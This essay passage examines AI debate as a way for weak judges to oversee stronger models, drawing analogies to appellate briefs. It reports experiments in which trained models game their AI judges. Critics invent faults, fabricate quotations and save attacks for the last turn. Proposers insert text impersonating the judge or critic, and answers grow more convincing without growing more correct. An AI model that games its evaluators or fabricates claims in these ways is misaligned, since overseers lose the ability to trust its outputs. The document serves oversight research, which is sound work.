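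The judge saw the problem and the proposer's full answer. The only information withheld was whether the answer was right. In every pairing, the debater was better at solving the problems than the judge. The gap was widest for Google's models on the puzzles, where the debater, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 62.5% and the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%.

Accuracy would be a misleading measure here, because consultancy makes judges inclined to accept. If 60.8% of answers are right, a judge who accepts everything is 60.8% accurate and useless. Elasky and colleagues used a measure called macro-F1 instead. For right answers, precision is the share of the judge's acceptances that were correct, and recall is the share of right answers that the judge accepted. F1 combines them as

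F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The same calculation for wrong answers gives a second F1, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. The judge that accepts every answer gets an F1 of 0.756 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.378.

Debate raised macro-F1 over consultancy by 14.0 to 15.7 percentage points in three pairings and made no detectable difference in the other two. Extra computing doesn't seem to explain the gains. When Elasky and colleagues gave judges two independent consultants on the programming problems, the second consultant made no significant difference to the larger judge's performance and made the smaller judge's worse.

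Rebuttals don't explain the gains either, since almost all the benefit came from the critic's first assessment. Removing the rebuttals left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged in the three pairings that gained, and 93.6% and 86.6% in the other two.

### Two conditions for a gain

Elasky and colleagues concluded that debate helps if the critic offers the judge a "usable advantage". This requires the critic to be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the problem and the answer. It also requires the judge to treat the critique as a claim to check rather than as testimony to summarise.

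The debater was better at checking answers than at producing them in all five pairings, but two of the pairings gained nothing, so this advantage isn't enough to guarantee a gain. In those two, the critic was little or no better than the unaided judge. Its margin over the judge was slightly negative for the gpt-oss pair (open-weight models from OpenAI) and 0.7 points for the smaller pair of Qwen models (from Alibaba).

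What a judge writes before its verdict shows whether it checked a claim or summarised it. Suppose a critic tells a manager that the third amendment does not cover the south roof. The manager can check the claim by opening page 530 and reading the amendment, or treat it as testimony, noting that the critic disputes coverage and considering which side sounds surer before deciding. Either way, the manager may reach the right answer and may write a page of explanation.

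Elasky and colleagues had another model, Claude Opus, read judges' explanations and record whether the judge had done any work of its own, such as tracing a program or deriving a puzzle's rule. The table shows the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had done such work.

| Debater and judge | Problems | Gain over consultancy | Answer only | Consultancy | Answer and critique | Full debate |
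|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

Where debate helped, judges checked 78% to 100% of the time, with or without a critic. The gpt-oss judge checked in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic and in 16% to 31% with one. The critic's presence seems to have made it less likely to check. The smaller Qwen judge showed a weaker version of the same pattern.

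The rates are rough because no one has yet checked the reviewing model's labels against human labels, and sampling error alone could put each figure off by 10 to 13 points. The drop in the gpt-oss pairing is much larger than that. But the experiment had only five pairings, and neither condition held in the two that gained nothing, so it can't show whether either condition would be enough without the other.

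### A critique the judge used and a critique it ignored

One programming problem asks for a tree with a given number of nodes and a given total for its subtree sizes. A node's subtree consists of the node and everything below it. With three nodes, the smallest possible total is 5, but the proposer's program also treated 3 and 4 as possible. Without a critic, the Qwen3.5-35B judge checked the problem's sample inputs and one trivial case, marked each as passing, and accepted the program. When a critic gave the correct formula for the smallest total, the judge created its own three-node test, traced the program on it, found that the resulting tree had the wrong total, and rejected the answer.

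The gpt-oss judge had an equally good lead but mishandled it. In a problem about blocking points on a grid, the critic correctly said that the program failed when the input was zero. The correct output was 1, but the program printed 4, not 0 as the critic had claimed. The judge drew up a table of test cases in which the program had a special rule for zero and printed 1. The program had no such rule, but the judge accepted the answer with 99% confidence.

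The judge had full access to the program, which was only a few lines long, and produced something that looked like a check. But it misread the program, and it had no outside source, like Westlaw, to correct its reading.

Telling the judge to check is not enough. The standard instructions in these experiments already told it to trace the program and to trust neither side's claims. Those instructions may even have done harm. In another problem, the proposer and critic both correctly described a working program, but the Qwen3.5-35B judge overruled them. It claimed that the program would overwrite the last item in a list, although the line above prevented that.

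Elasky and colleagues suspected that the instruction to find a concrete counterexample had encouraged the judge to make one up, so they reran the Qwen judge with simpler instructions. Its macro-F1 rose from 0.692 to 0.774 in consultancy but only from 0.833 to 0.847 in debate. This reduced debate's advantage to 7.3 points, which is the fairer estimate for this pairing. The same change made the gpt-oss judge worse, partly because it more often failed to put its verdict in the required format.

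A judge can also check carefully but check the wrong thing. When judges accepted wrong answers in the logic puzzles, it was nearly always because they had adopted the proposer's rule and tested only whether the answer followed it. A law clerk who looked up only the pages that Harlow's brief cites would make the same mistake, finding each quotation where the brief says it is but missing the heading.

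### How far the judge depends on the critic

If debate helps because of the critic's advantage, a stronger judge should need it less. Elasky and colleagues tested this by replacing the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the model that did the debating. Macro-F1 rose from 0.692 to 0.805 in consultancy but only from 0.833 to 0.837 in debate, so debate's advantage fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. With the simpler instructions, it fell to 1.9 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Debate had brought the weaker judge roughly to the level the stronger judge reached without debate.

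The high rates of checking also need some qualification. In a June update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) separated cases where the critic was right from cases where it was wrong. For the larger Qwen pairing on code, the judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. For gpt-oss, the figures were 0.903 and 0.564. Elasky and colleagues wrote that the judge is probably "just rubber stamping" much of the time.

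This seems to conflict with the finding that the judge checks nearly everything, but the rates in the table cover only correct verdicts. Critics are also more likely to be wrong about hard problems, which the judge would find hard too. Still, a judge that accepts the critic's errors about half the time adds little protection. The judge and critic in each pairing also came from the same family of models, so they may miss the same errors.

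The June update added mathematics problems, on which gpt-oss had a macro-F1 of 0.750 when the judge saw only the answer, 0.746 with debate, and 0.682 with consultancy. Debate scored higher than consultancy only because the consultant's advocacy misled the judge.

A commenter on the update objected that macro-F1 could favour debate even if the judge were guessing, because it rewards a balance between acceptances and rejections. Elasky and colleagues recalculated the results with balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's success rates on right and wrong answers. Debate's gain was still 13.1 to 14.3 points in the three original pairings that had shown one, and the other two still showed no clear gain.

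The same commenter objected that a critic who is free to agree is not an adversary. Elasky and colleagues accepted that their form of debate is collaborative. Their critics sometimes made things up without being trained to. On the programming problems, they raised false objections to correct programs in 3.0% to 10.7% of debates, and most of their other errors were missed faults. These figures could be quite different for a critic trained on thousands of problems and rewarded whenever the judge sided with it.

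### Training against such a judge

A judge that can't check an answer has to go by how plausible it looks, so a model trained on its verdicts will learn to produce plausible answers, whether or not they are correct. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 models on school-level mathematics problems using the verdicts of a judge without an answer key. The share of answers that passed the judge rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at 20%.

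An opponent is supposed to prevent this by telling the judge what is wrong, and some evidence from hidden-text debates suggests that it can. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that judges became more accurate after debaters had trained to win, with no similar improvement from training consultants. The experimenters had trained the judge too, because an untrained GPT-4 Turbo judge agreed with consultants 72% of the time, though only half of them were defending the right answer. They used human verdicts from earlier debates and consultancies to make the judge less gullible and its probabilities more realistic.

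The results are less reassuring when debaters have no hidden text to quote. Kenton and colleagues discuss a concurrent experiment in which another team trained debaters on easier mathematics problems with a weaker AI judge. The proposer's answers became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious critiques.

Critics in that experiment came to attack almost every proposal in harsh, emotive language, calling correct solutions incomplete or not good enough to count as proofs. When the protocol gave them two turns, they learned to say in the first turn that the proposal seemed correct, then condemn it in the second, after the proposer had replied. The judge rejected more and more correct answers. A stronger judge did too, though its rejections increased more slowly.

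The critic's reward rose whenever the judge rejected a proposal, even if the proposal was correct, and the critic also spoke last. The team thought both features contributed. It trained on one set of problems, with one run per version of the protocol, so the result shows that this can happen but is little evidence of how often it will.

Oddly, the proposer improved while the judge got worse. One explanation is that a judge who rejects most proposals may still reject good ones a little less often than bad ones, which gives the proposer a reason to be right. A developer who only wants good proposals might accept a worse judge, but someone who relies on the verdicts, as the claims manager does, could not.

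Kenton and colleagues point out that the other team's model had almost mastered its problems before training began, and that the team had to limit how long the model could reason. Their own experiment used harder problems and a word limit on critiques, and the judge did much better. But when they weakened the judge, its critics routinely made up quotations from the proposer's solution, and the judge believed them even though it could read the solution. A tool that checked quotations against the solution would have caught every fake one.

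### A reward is not a sanction

A court can sanction a lawyer for inventing a flaw in the other side's argument even if the client wins, so lawyers have a reason not to do it beyond the risk of losing. A debater in training has only its reward to consider, so if a spurious critique wins, training makes similar critiques more likely, and nothing later takes the reward back.

Suppose, for illustration, that a proposal is correct and that the critic's reward is the chance that the judge rejects it. A critic that admits it found no fault gets roughly 0. A critic that invents a fault and persuades the judge three times in ten gets 0.3. This reward favors inventing faults even if they rarely persuade the judge, because a failed attempt leaves the critic no worse off than honesty would.

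With a penalty of *F* whenever the proposer exposes an invention, a critic who is exposed seven times in ten averages 0.3 − 0.7*F* and no longer benefits from inventing once *F* exceeds about 0.43. If the judge recognises an exposed invention only once in ten times, *F* must exceed 3. A weaker judge therefore requires a larger penalty, and will more often impose it on an honest critic whom the judge has misunderstood.

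Irving and colleagues originally proposed that a debater caught in a lie should lose. Michael and colleagues dropped this rule. Their honest debaters sometimes misread the story, and the judge could not always tell whether anybody had lied. Judges still usually turned against a debater caught in an obvious lie, and in at least one debate this was an honest debater who had thought a lie would help.

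Elasky and colleagues have proposed a reward that penalizes failed objections, but they have not yet trained with it. When the critic disagrees with the proposer, one of them gains and the other loses. When they agree, both lose if the answer is wrong, and neither gains or loses if it is right. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, the rule deters false objections only when the judge rejects most of them. A critic that invents a fault and convinces the judge three times in ten averages −0.4, so it does better to agree with a correct answer. If it convinces the judge six times in ten, it averages +0.2 and does better to object.

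To punish a lawyer for citing an invented case, a judge only has to establish that the case does not exist, not assess the lawyer's argument. Debate designers could penalise a false quotation in the same way, because a machine can detect it with certainty. No such check exists for a critic's claim that a step in a proof does not follow. Somebody has to understand the step to decide whether the claim deserves a penalty, and the debate is held because the judge might not understand it.

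Courts can also change their practices, as the Tenth Circuit did with its certification rule. In these training experiments, the judge did not change, so a trick that worked on it once could work again on later problems.

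## Who speaks first and who speaks last

In the experiment where critics learned to condemn correct answers, the critic spoke last, and the researchers thought this was part of the problem. Appeals also give the attacking side the last written turn, since Harlow may reply to Brent's brief.

### Why the appellant opens and closes

A court of appeals presumes that the judgment is correct. The appellant has to show that the district judge made an error and, usually, that the error affected the result. The appellee doesn't have to show anything, and wins if the briefs don't persuade the panel that the judge was wrong.

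This burden explains why Harlow opens. The district judge may have made a dozen rulings, and Brent can't defend them sensibly until Harlow has chosen which to attack. The burden is also the usual justification for letting Harlow close, since Harlow loses if the panel is undecided and the last word partly compensates for that. Oral argument follows the same order. Under Rule 34, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, the appellant "opens and concludes the argument". In federal criminal trials, the prosecution has the burden, and it also gives the first and last closing arguments, with the defence in between.

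Many debates have no such burden. If the claims manager hears two AI systems and thinks "yes" and "no" are equally likely, neither answer wins by default. Giving one debater the last word therefore favours that side without offsetting any handicap. But a designer can create a burden by telling the judge to accept the proposed answer only if the debate has proved it. The proposer then has a claim to the last turn.

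If the district judge's ruling counts as the proposal, an appeal has four turns: the ruling, Harlow's attack, Brent's defence and Harlow's second attack. That makes the order ABAB, with the critic last. The critics in the training experiment also had two turns when they learned to save their attack for the second. Harlow would find this harder, because courts generally refuse to consider points an appellant saves for the reply.

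### When both sides appeal

Suppose Brent had also sued Harlow for an unpaid final instalment of the contract price, and the district judge had rejected that claim. Harlow appeals on the warranty, and Brent files a cross-appeal on the payment. Brent needs a cross-appeal because it wants the judgment changed. If it only wanted to defend the judgment on different grounds, it could do so in an ordinary response.

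Rule 28.1, which took effect in 2005, governs the briefs in cross-appeals. Before then, the federal rules barely covered cross-appeals, and courts had filled the gap with conflicting local rules, according to the committee note reprinted in govinfo (2011). Under the Second Circuit's *FRAP 28.1. Cross-Appeals*, the party who files a notice of appeal first is the appellant. If both file on the same day, the plaintiff in the district court is the appellant. The parties can agree on a different arrangement, and the court can order one.

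An earlier approach made the plaintiff the appellant regardless of who filed first. A rules committee paper on the U.S. Courts website explains why this "does not always make sense". A defendant who loses at trial often appeals, and the plaintiff then files a "protective" appeal, raising a few complaints of its own in case the defendant succeeds. This plaintiff mainly wants to defend the judgment, so it would be odd to make it argue first against it.

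Harlow filed first, so the briefs come in this order:

1. Harlow opens on the warranty, within 40 days after the record is filed.
2. Brent responds on the warranty and opens on the payment, within 30 days. CustomsMobile's *Rule 28.1. Cross-Appeals* shows that it must do both in the same brief.
3. Harlow responds on the payment and may reply on the warranty, within another 30 days.
4. Brent may reply on the payment, within 21 days. The limit was 14 days in the 2011 text, before an amendment in 2018.

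Brent files the last brief, but the rule confines it to the issues in the cross-appeal, so Brent can't use it to answer what Harlow wrote about the warranty in the third brief. Each side therefore opens and closes the argument on the issue where it has to show error. The word limits for the four briefs, in order, are 13,000, 15,300, 13,000 and 6,500, so Harlow gets 26,000 words in all and Brent gets 21,800.

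Alaska's rules also permit combined briefs, but the Alaska Court System tells litigants that most people file two complete sets of briefs instead, because this is less confusing and leaves more room for the cross-appeal.

The order of briefs in a cross-appeal would suit a debate in which each AI system proposes its own answer. Each system could open and close the argument over its own answer, so neither would have the last word on both.

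### Which turn goes unanswered

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, distinguished two ways of running a round of debate. In sequential turns, the second debater sees what the first has written before answering. In simultaneous turns, both write at once and see only the earlier rounds. The table shows what this means for the two debaters, A and B.

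| Order | What A can answer | What B can answer | What goes unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | Nothing | A's answer | B's critique |
| ABA | B's critique | A's answer | A's rebuttal |
| Three sequential rounds, A first in each | B's first two turns | All three of A's turns | B's third turn |
| Three simultaneous rounds | B's first two turns | A's first two turns | Both third turns |

In *n* sequential rounds, the second debater can answer all *n* of the first debater's turns, but the first can answer only *n* − 1 of the second's. Adding one more turn gives the last, unanswered turn to the other side. In *n* simultaneous rounds, each debater can answer *n* − 1 of the other's turns, so in a single round neither can answer the other.

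Simultaneous turns also leave the order of presentation in place. In Kenton and colleagues' transcripts, the debater called Alice always appeared above the one called Bob, so the judge encountered her argument first even when they had written at the same time and Bob had no more information than she did.

### An advantage for the second debater

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) compared the two formats directly in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. They started with 300 questions of morals or opinion, such as whether a teacher should ignore a student's cheating. They put these to four models (GPT-o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) and kept the 145 on which no model changed its answer when the wording changed. The models then debated one another in all six pairings, with three turns each of about 200 words. A weaker model,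 Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged every debate.

In the sequential format, each pair debated each question twice, with each model opening once. If order made no difference, the second debater would win about 145 of each pair's 290 debates. The second debater won significantly more than that in five of the six pairings. The exception was GPT-o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, where GPT-o3 won 76% of the debates.

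These questions have no agreed answers, so nobody can calculate how often the judge was right. Even a large advantage for the second debater would not show that sequential turns make judges less accurate.

The experiment also confounded speaking order with choice of side, because the opener chose which position to defend and the second debater had to take the other. Before choosing, the opener read a description of the judge that the experimenters had written to clash with the opener's own view. Openers often switched sides to suit this imaginary judge, but the real judge had no such personality and was instructed to be objective.

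Suppose a model initially answers that the teacher should not ignore the cheating. Its prompt then describes the judge as lenient, so it opens the debate by arguing that the teacher should let the matter go. Its opponent is left to defend the model's initial answer, which the real judge may favor. Carro and colleagues found that models were less persuasive when they argued against their own earlier answers. They also found that the judge picked the same side of a question in 86% of sequential debates on average, regardless of which debater argued for it. Some, perhaps most, of the second debater's advantage could therefore come from having the easier side.

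Because of this finding, other researchers used simultaneous turns in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference in judges' accuracy between sequential and simultaneous turns on questions with known answers, and concluded that the asymmetry of sequential turns was unimportant. But average accuracy can stay the same even when judges favour one speaking position. Suppose a judge would be right 70% of the time if order had no effect, and that speaking second adds 10 percentage points to a debater's chance of winning. The judge is then right 80% of the time when the honest debater speaks second and 60% when the honest debater speaks first. If each order is equally common, average accuracy is still 70%.

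### An advantage for the first debater

An experiment with human judges suggests the opposite. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had AI systems debate four short detective stories. One side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The two sides described the scene, made their accusations, and then gave rebuttals, with the same side going first at each stage. Each of the 369 participants read one debate and named the culprit, earning a small bonus for a correct answer.

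Liu and colleagues mainly tested whether manipulative rhetoric sways people. They rewrote one side's arguments and rebuttals in one of four ways: planting a favourable idea early, inserting logical fallacies, adding technical jargon, or padding the text. The rewritten side accused the culprit in some cases and the innocent suspect in others. On average, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own.

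Two features of the design probably make this effect larger than it would be in an ordinary debate. Liu and colleagues first tested each rewritten debate on six AI judges, and kept it only if at least one moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. They also left the opponent's turns unchanged from the plain version, so the opponent never had a chance to point out a fallacy or translate the jargon. The result shows that people are susceptible to these techniques when nobody exposes them, but it is weaker evidence about what happens when an opponent can respond.

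Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Among the 72 people who read a debate without manipulation, the figures were 75% and 32%. If speaking order caused these differences, it mattered much more than the rhetoric did, and the last, unanswered rebuttal, which the side that spoke second always had, was not much help.

However, the order never changed within a story. The side accusing the culprit went first in two stories and second in the other two. Liu and colleagues regarded this as balanced, but the stories varied in difficulty. Among participants who explained their verdicts, accuracy ranged from 29% on a story about a missing briefcase to 72% on one about a missing quarterback. If the true side happened to go first in the easier stories, the same gap would appear even if order had no effect.

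Hundreds of participants don't solve this problem, because there are only four stories. There are six ways to choose which two have the true side first. Even if the true side opened in the two stories with the highest accuracy, chance alone would produce that arrangement one time in six. To separate order from difficulty, an experimenter would have to run each story in both orders.

First speakers also have an advantage when AI models discuss a question as a group and then vote. *When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026) grouped one strong model with two weaker ones. When the strong and weak models began with different answers and the group settled on one of them, it chose the strong model's answer 80% of the time if that model spoke first and 59% if it spoke last. But the speakers in these groups also vote, so the first speaker can win by changing the others' minds. A debater with an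 assigned side keeps arguing for it whatever the opponent says, so the first speaker in a debate can win only by persuading the judge.

### Order in mock trials

*Order of Presentation at Trial* (Walker, Thibaut and Andreoli, 1972) distinguished the order in which the two sides present from the order in which each side arranges its own evidence. In its experiment, the side that presented second had the advantage. *The Robustness of the Recency Effect* (Furnham, 1986) and *Finishing Strong* (Costabile and Klein, 2005) also found that later evidence had more influence on people judging legal cases.

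Timing can change which side benefits from the order. In *Recency and Primacy in Persuasion as a Function of the Timing of Speeches and Measurements* (1959), Miller and Campbell edited the transcript of a real damages suit so that each side's case formed a single block. When a week separated the blocks and people gave their opinions right after the second, the second side had the advantage. When the blocks came together and people gave their opinions a week later, the first side had it. With no delay at either point, neither side had a clear advantage. Liu and colleagues' experiment had roughly this no-delay timing, since participants read the whole debate and then gave a verdict, which is a further reason to doubt that order alone explains a 22-point gap.

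Mock jurors hear or read a case once, in the order the experimenter chooses. Appellate judges usually receive all the briefs together, although the parties wrote them weeks apart. A judge can read Harlow's reply first, go back to the opening brief, and reread Brent's response before deciding. So the last brief's main advantage is probably that nobody has answered it, not that the judge read it most recently. The same may be true when a human judge reads a written debate, if the software allows scrolling. An AI judge has the whole transcript at once, but it can still favour an argument because of where it appears in the transcript.

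### What a judge can learn from the order

Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, showed that a judge who has time for only a few arguments may do better by taking their order into account, so an effect of order need not be a mistake. They modelled a debate as a game with five facts, each equally likely to favour either side. The right decision is the one that most of the facts support.

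In the roof case, the five facts could be reports from five engineers, each blaming either Brent's work or Harlow's drains. Both debaters know all five conclusions, but the judge has time to hear only two. Each debater can cite only reports that favour its side, and can't misstate them. There are 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations of conclusions, and Glazer and Rubinstein looked for the debate rules that lead to the fewest wrong decisions.

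If Harlow's debater speaks alone and cites two reports, the judge will make at least 4 wrong decisions in 32. The judge can achieve this minimum by siding with Harlow if it cites two of the first three engineers, or both of the last two. Any three reports must include such a pair, so Harlow always wins when it should. But it also wins when one of those four pairs is all it has.

If each debater cites one report simultaneously, the best result is the equivalent of 5 wrong decisions. If Harlow's debater cites one report and Brent's then answers with one, it is 3. This rule achieves it:

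| Harlow cites engineer | Brent wins only by answering with engineer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

Suppose engineers 1, 2 and 4 blame Brent's work. Harlow cites engineer 1. Brent needs engineer 2 to answer, but engineer 2 also blames Brent's work, so Harlow wins, as it should with a majority of the engineers on its side. The judge has heard at most one report on each side, but can infer from Brent's failure to cite engineer 2 that this engineer also supports Harlow. The rule gives the wrong result if only engineers 1 and 2, or only 3 and 4, blame Brent's work, because Harlow then wins with a minority. It also gives the wrong result if only engineers 1, 3 and 5 do, because Harlow then loses with a majority.

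Under this rule, the order in which the judge hears two reports can decide the case. Harlow wins if Harlow cites engineer 1 and Brent answers with engineer 3, and also if Harlow cites engineer 3 and Brent answers with engineer 1, so neither report is stronger than the other. The outcome depends on whether a debater had the required answer to the report its opponent had just cited. The judge could not learn this if the debaters took their turns simultaneously.

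The model depends on the strong assumptions that the debaters know everything relevant and can't lie, and that the judge announces a rule in advance and sticks to it. Software that verifies quotations comes close to ensuring that debaters can't lie, but only when the debate is about a text. There is also no reason to think that the order effects in Carro and colleagues' or Liu and colleagues' experiments came from judges following such a rule. Still, the model gives designers a reason to keep replies, even though sequential turns treat the two sides unequally.

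### Swapping the order

One remedy is to show the judge the same debate twice, swapping the order of the two sides the second time, and average the verdicts. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) did this with three-round debates in which an AI judge could also declare a tie. If a judge gives one side a 70% chance of being right when its argument comes first and 50% when it comes second, the average is 60%. The 20-point gap also shows how much the judge relied on position. A person who has already read the debate can't judge it afresh, so with human judges this remedy requires two people.

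Judging both orders doubles the number of judgements, and Kenton and colleagues tested whether this was worthwhile. Their AI judges often favoured the first or second answer, and did so more in debates than in other protocols, although these debates used simultaneous turns. Judging both orders made no significant difference to average accuracy, and they suggested that it was enough to put the correct answer first or second at random.

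Randomising the order is adequate for a researcher who wants an average over many questions. It prevents an error that Kenton and colleagues noticed in earlier work by Khan and colleagues. Khan's tests that used only one order always put the correct answer first, so a judge who preferred first answers would have looked better than it was. Randomising helps the claims manager much less, because the manager has only one decision to make and still favours whichever side comes first, with a coin toss deciding which side benefits.

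When debaters write their turns simultaneously, neither can read the other's turn for that round before writing. An experimenter can also swap the order of the two turns within a round, and the transcript will still make sense because neither refers to the other. However, both final turns go unanswered, so a debater can save its most misleading claim for the last round. Courts of appeals sometimes accept this risk when they ask both sides to file extra briefs on the same day, usually on a single question that the court has chosen.

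A true reply has to be read after the argument it answers. If the judge reads Harlow's point about the third amendment before Brent's point about the heading of Schedule F, Harlow's point will seem to answer nothing. Carro and colleagues gave this reason for not swapping the order of the arguments in their sequential debates. They had the pair debate again with the other model opening, but that is a different test because both models write new arguments the second time.

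In a debate between a proposer and a critic, the proposer has to speak first because the critic needs a proposal to criticise. If the question has only two possible answers, the designer can run two debates, one in which the proposer argues that the warranty covers the south roof and another in which the proposer argues that it does not. A judge who accepts both proposals, or rejects both, must have made a mistake in one of the debates.

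## What a reply adds after the opening and the response

A reply brief lets the appellant answer the defence that the appellee chose. Harlow's lawyer writes the opening brief without knowing how Brent will defend the judgment. By the time the reply is due, the lawyer has read Brent's response and knows that it depends on the heading "North Building".

### What Harlow's reply is for

The judges now know that the heading of Schedule F names the other warehouse. Unless Harlow can explain the heading, the best quotation in its opening brief does little to support its case. So the reply should begin with the third amendment, which extended every schedule to both buildings. If Brent quoted a case misleadingly, the reply can also supply the missing sentence and its page number. It doesn't need to restate the facts or the argument about clause 14, because the judges already have the opening brief.

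A reply is optional. If Brent merely defended the district judge's reasoning, Harlow would lose little by not filing a reply, because Harlow would already have answered that reasoning in the opening brief.

It is hard to measure how often a reply changes the result of an appeal, because no court decides the same appeal twice, once with the reply and once without it. Comparing appeals that had replies with those that didn't would be misleading, since appellants choose whether to file one, and those who don't may have weaker cases or less money for lawyers. Judges can say whether they find replies useful, but after reading all three briefs they may not know which one persuaded them. Debate researchers can test the effect of a rebuttal directly by running the same protocol with and without it.

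### Early experiments with human judges

The first results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions about long stories. Each argument had up to 500 characters and came with one to three quotations. Online workers then had 90 seconds to choose an answer, with the whole story on screen. They did best when they saw the quotations without the arguments.

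Parrish and colleagues thought the format might be partly to blame. Each writer had argued for an answer without addressing the opposing argument or pointing out its mistakes. They suggested that debate might need more than one turn.

Most of the same team added a second turn later that year, in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). Professional writers wrote counter-arguments to the old arguments, with instructions to attack them and not just support the other answer. One old argument was that an alien ship was taking its passengers to bounty hunters, and the counter-argument was that the story mentions no bounty hunters. Sixteen judges, chosen for their performance in a pilot, gave one verdict after the arguments and another after the counter-arguments. They had up to five minutes for each and could abstain.

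When judges had little reason to abstain, they were right 72.8% of the time before the counter-arguments and 72.2% after them. When they saw only the quotations, they were right 74.8% of the time at both points. With a stronger incentive to abstain when unsure, the share of right verdicts rose from 60.6% to 64.7% after the counter-arguments. But it also rose from 63.3% to 66.7% when judges saw only the quotations, so most of the increase probably didn't come from the replies. Parrish and colleagues found no significant effect of the arguments, the second turn or the incentive when they left out abstentions.

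These judges could look through the story themselves, so they had less need for a reply. However, the judge in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* could not read the story, and it also did equally well on debates of one turn and two. Training the debaters, by contrast, raised its accuracy by 4 percentage points.

### A mathematics experiment with the same order as an appeal

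In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a rebuttal during training. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), an AI judge's verdicts provide the reward. Their ABA protocol has an opening, a response and a reply, the same order as an appeal with a reply brief.

The problems resemble those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong secondary-school students. Half were used for training and half for testing. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve 66.7% of the test problems on its own. The Gemini 2.5 Flash model that played both debaters started slightly below that accuracy and soon exceeded it. Each debater reasoned privately before writing, and the judge and the other debater saw only what it wrote.

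The proposer's reward was *r*, the share of the judge's eight votes that accepted its answer, and the critic's was 1 − *r*, so six accepting votes gave them 0.75 and 0.25. The two rewards always add up to 1, which makes the game constant-sum. In ABA, the rebuttal earned the same *r* as the solution. The judge had instructions to rule on the original answer, so the proposer could use the rebuttal only to make the judge more likely to accept that answer, not to correct a mistake in it.

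To measure how well the judge separated right answers from wrong ones, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, TN the wrong answers it rejects, FP the wrong answers it accepts, and FN the right answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts have no relation to the truth scores 0. Suppose a proposer gives 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones both before and after training, but learns to write more convincingly:

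| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Average reward | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63 of 70 | 12 of 30 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| After training | 69 of 70 | 27 of 30 | 0.96 | 0.20 |

The reward has gone up although the proposer is no better at mathematics. Kenton and colleagues treated a falling MCC as the sign of reward hacking. In their experiment, the MCC fell steadily under A but stayed stable for much longer under AB.

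Adding the critic raised peak accuracy from 72.63% to 74.74%, while training on the answer key reached 77.30%. The critic therefore recovered about 45% of the gap:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45

The figure for A combines three training runs and the figure for AB combines four, while the 77.30% comes from a single run. Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.87% probability that AB has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident, because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

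Extra turns also slow training. In AB, only about half of each batch trained the proposer to write solutions, and Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two players stable. In ABA, that share falls to about a third, because the training procedure picks one of the three turns at random to improve.

### What the proposer wrote when nobody answered

Under A, the proposer learned to write remarks in which an invented opponent agreed with it. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained remarks that impersonated the judge or the absent critic.

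In one problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters on top of a secretary's pile, one at a time and in order, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. At lunch, the secretary mentions that letter 8 is done. The problem asks how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. The proposer assumed the secretary would always type letter 9 first after lunch, so only the choice among letters 1 to 7 mattered, and it answered 2⁷ = 128. It added a running commentary in which the critic "can't find flaws" and the judge finds the logic good, and the actual judge accepted the answer.

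The right answer is 704. Letter 9 may already be typed, or it may arrive after the secretary has typed some of the older letters. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, letter 9 can go in any of *k* + 1 places in the afternoon's order or not appear in it, which gives *k* + 2 possibilities. Adding these up over every possible set of remaining letters gives 704. A real critic could have exposed the mistake by asking when letter 9 arrived.

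The judge's written evaluations also shrank during training under A, from about 3,000 words to 500, and became more superficial.

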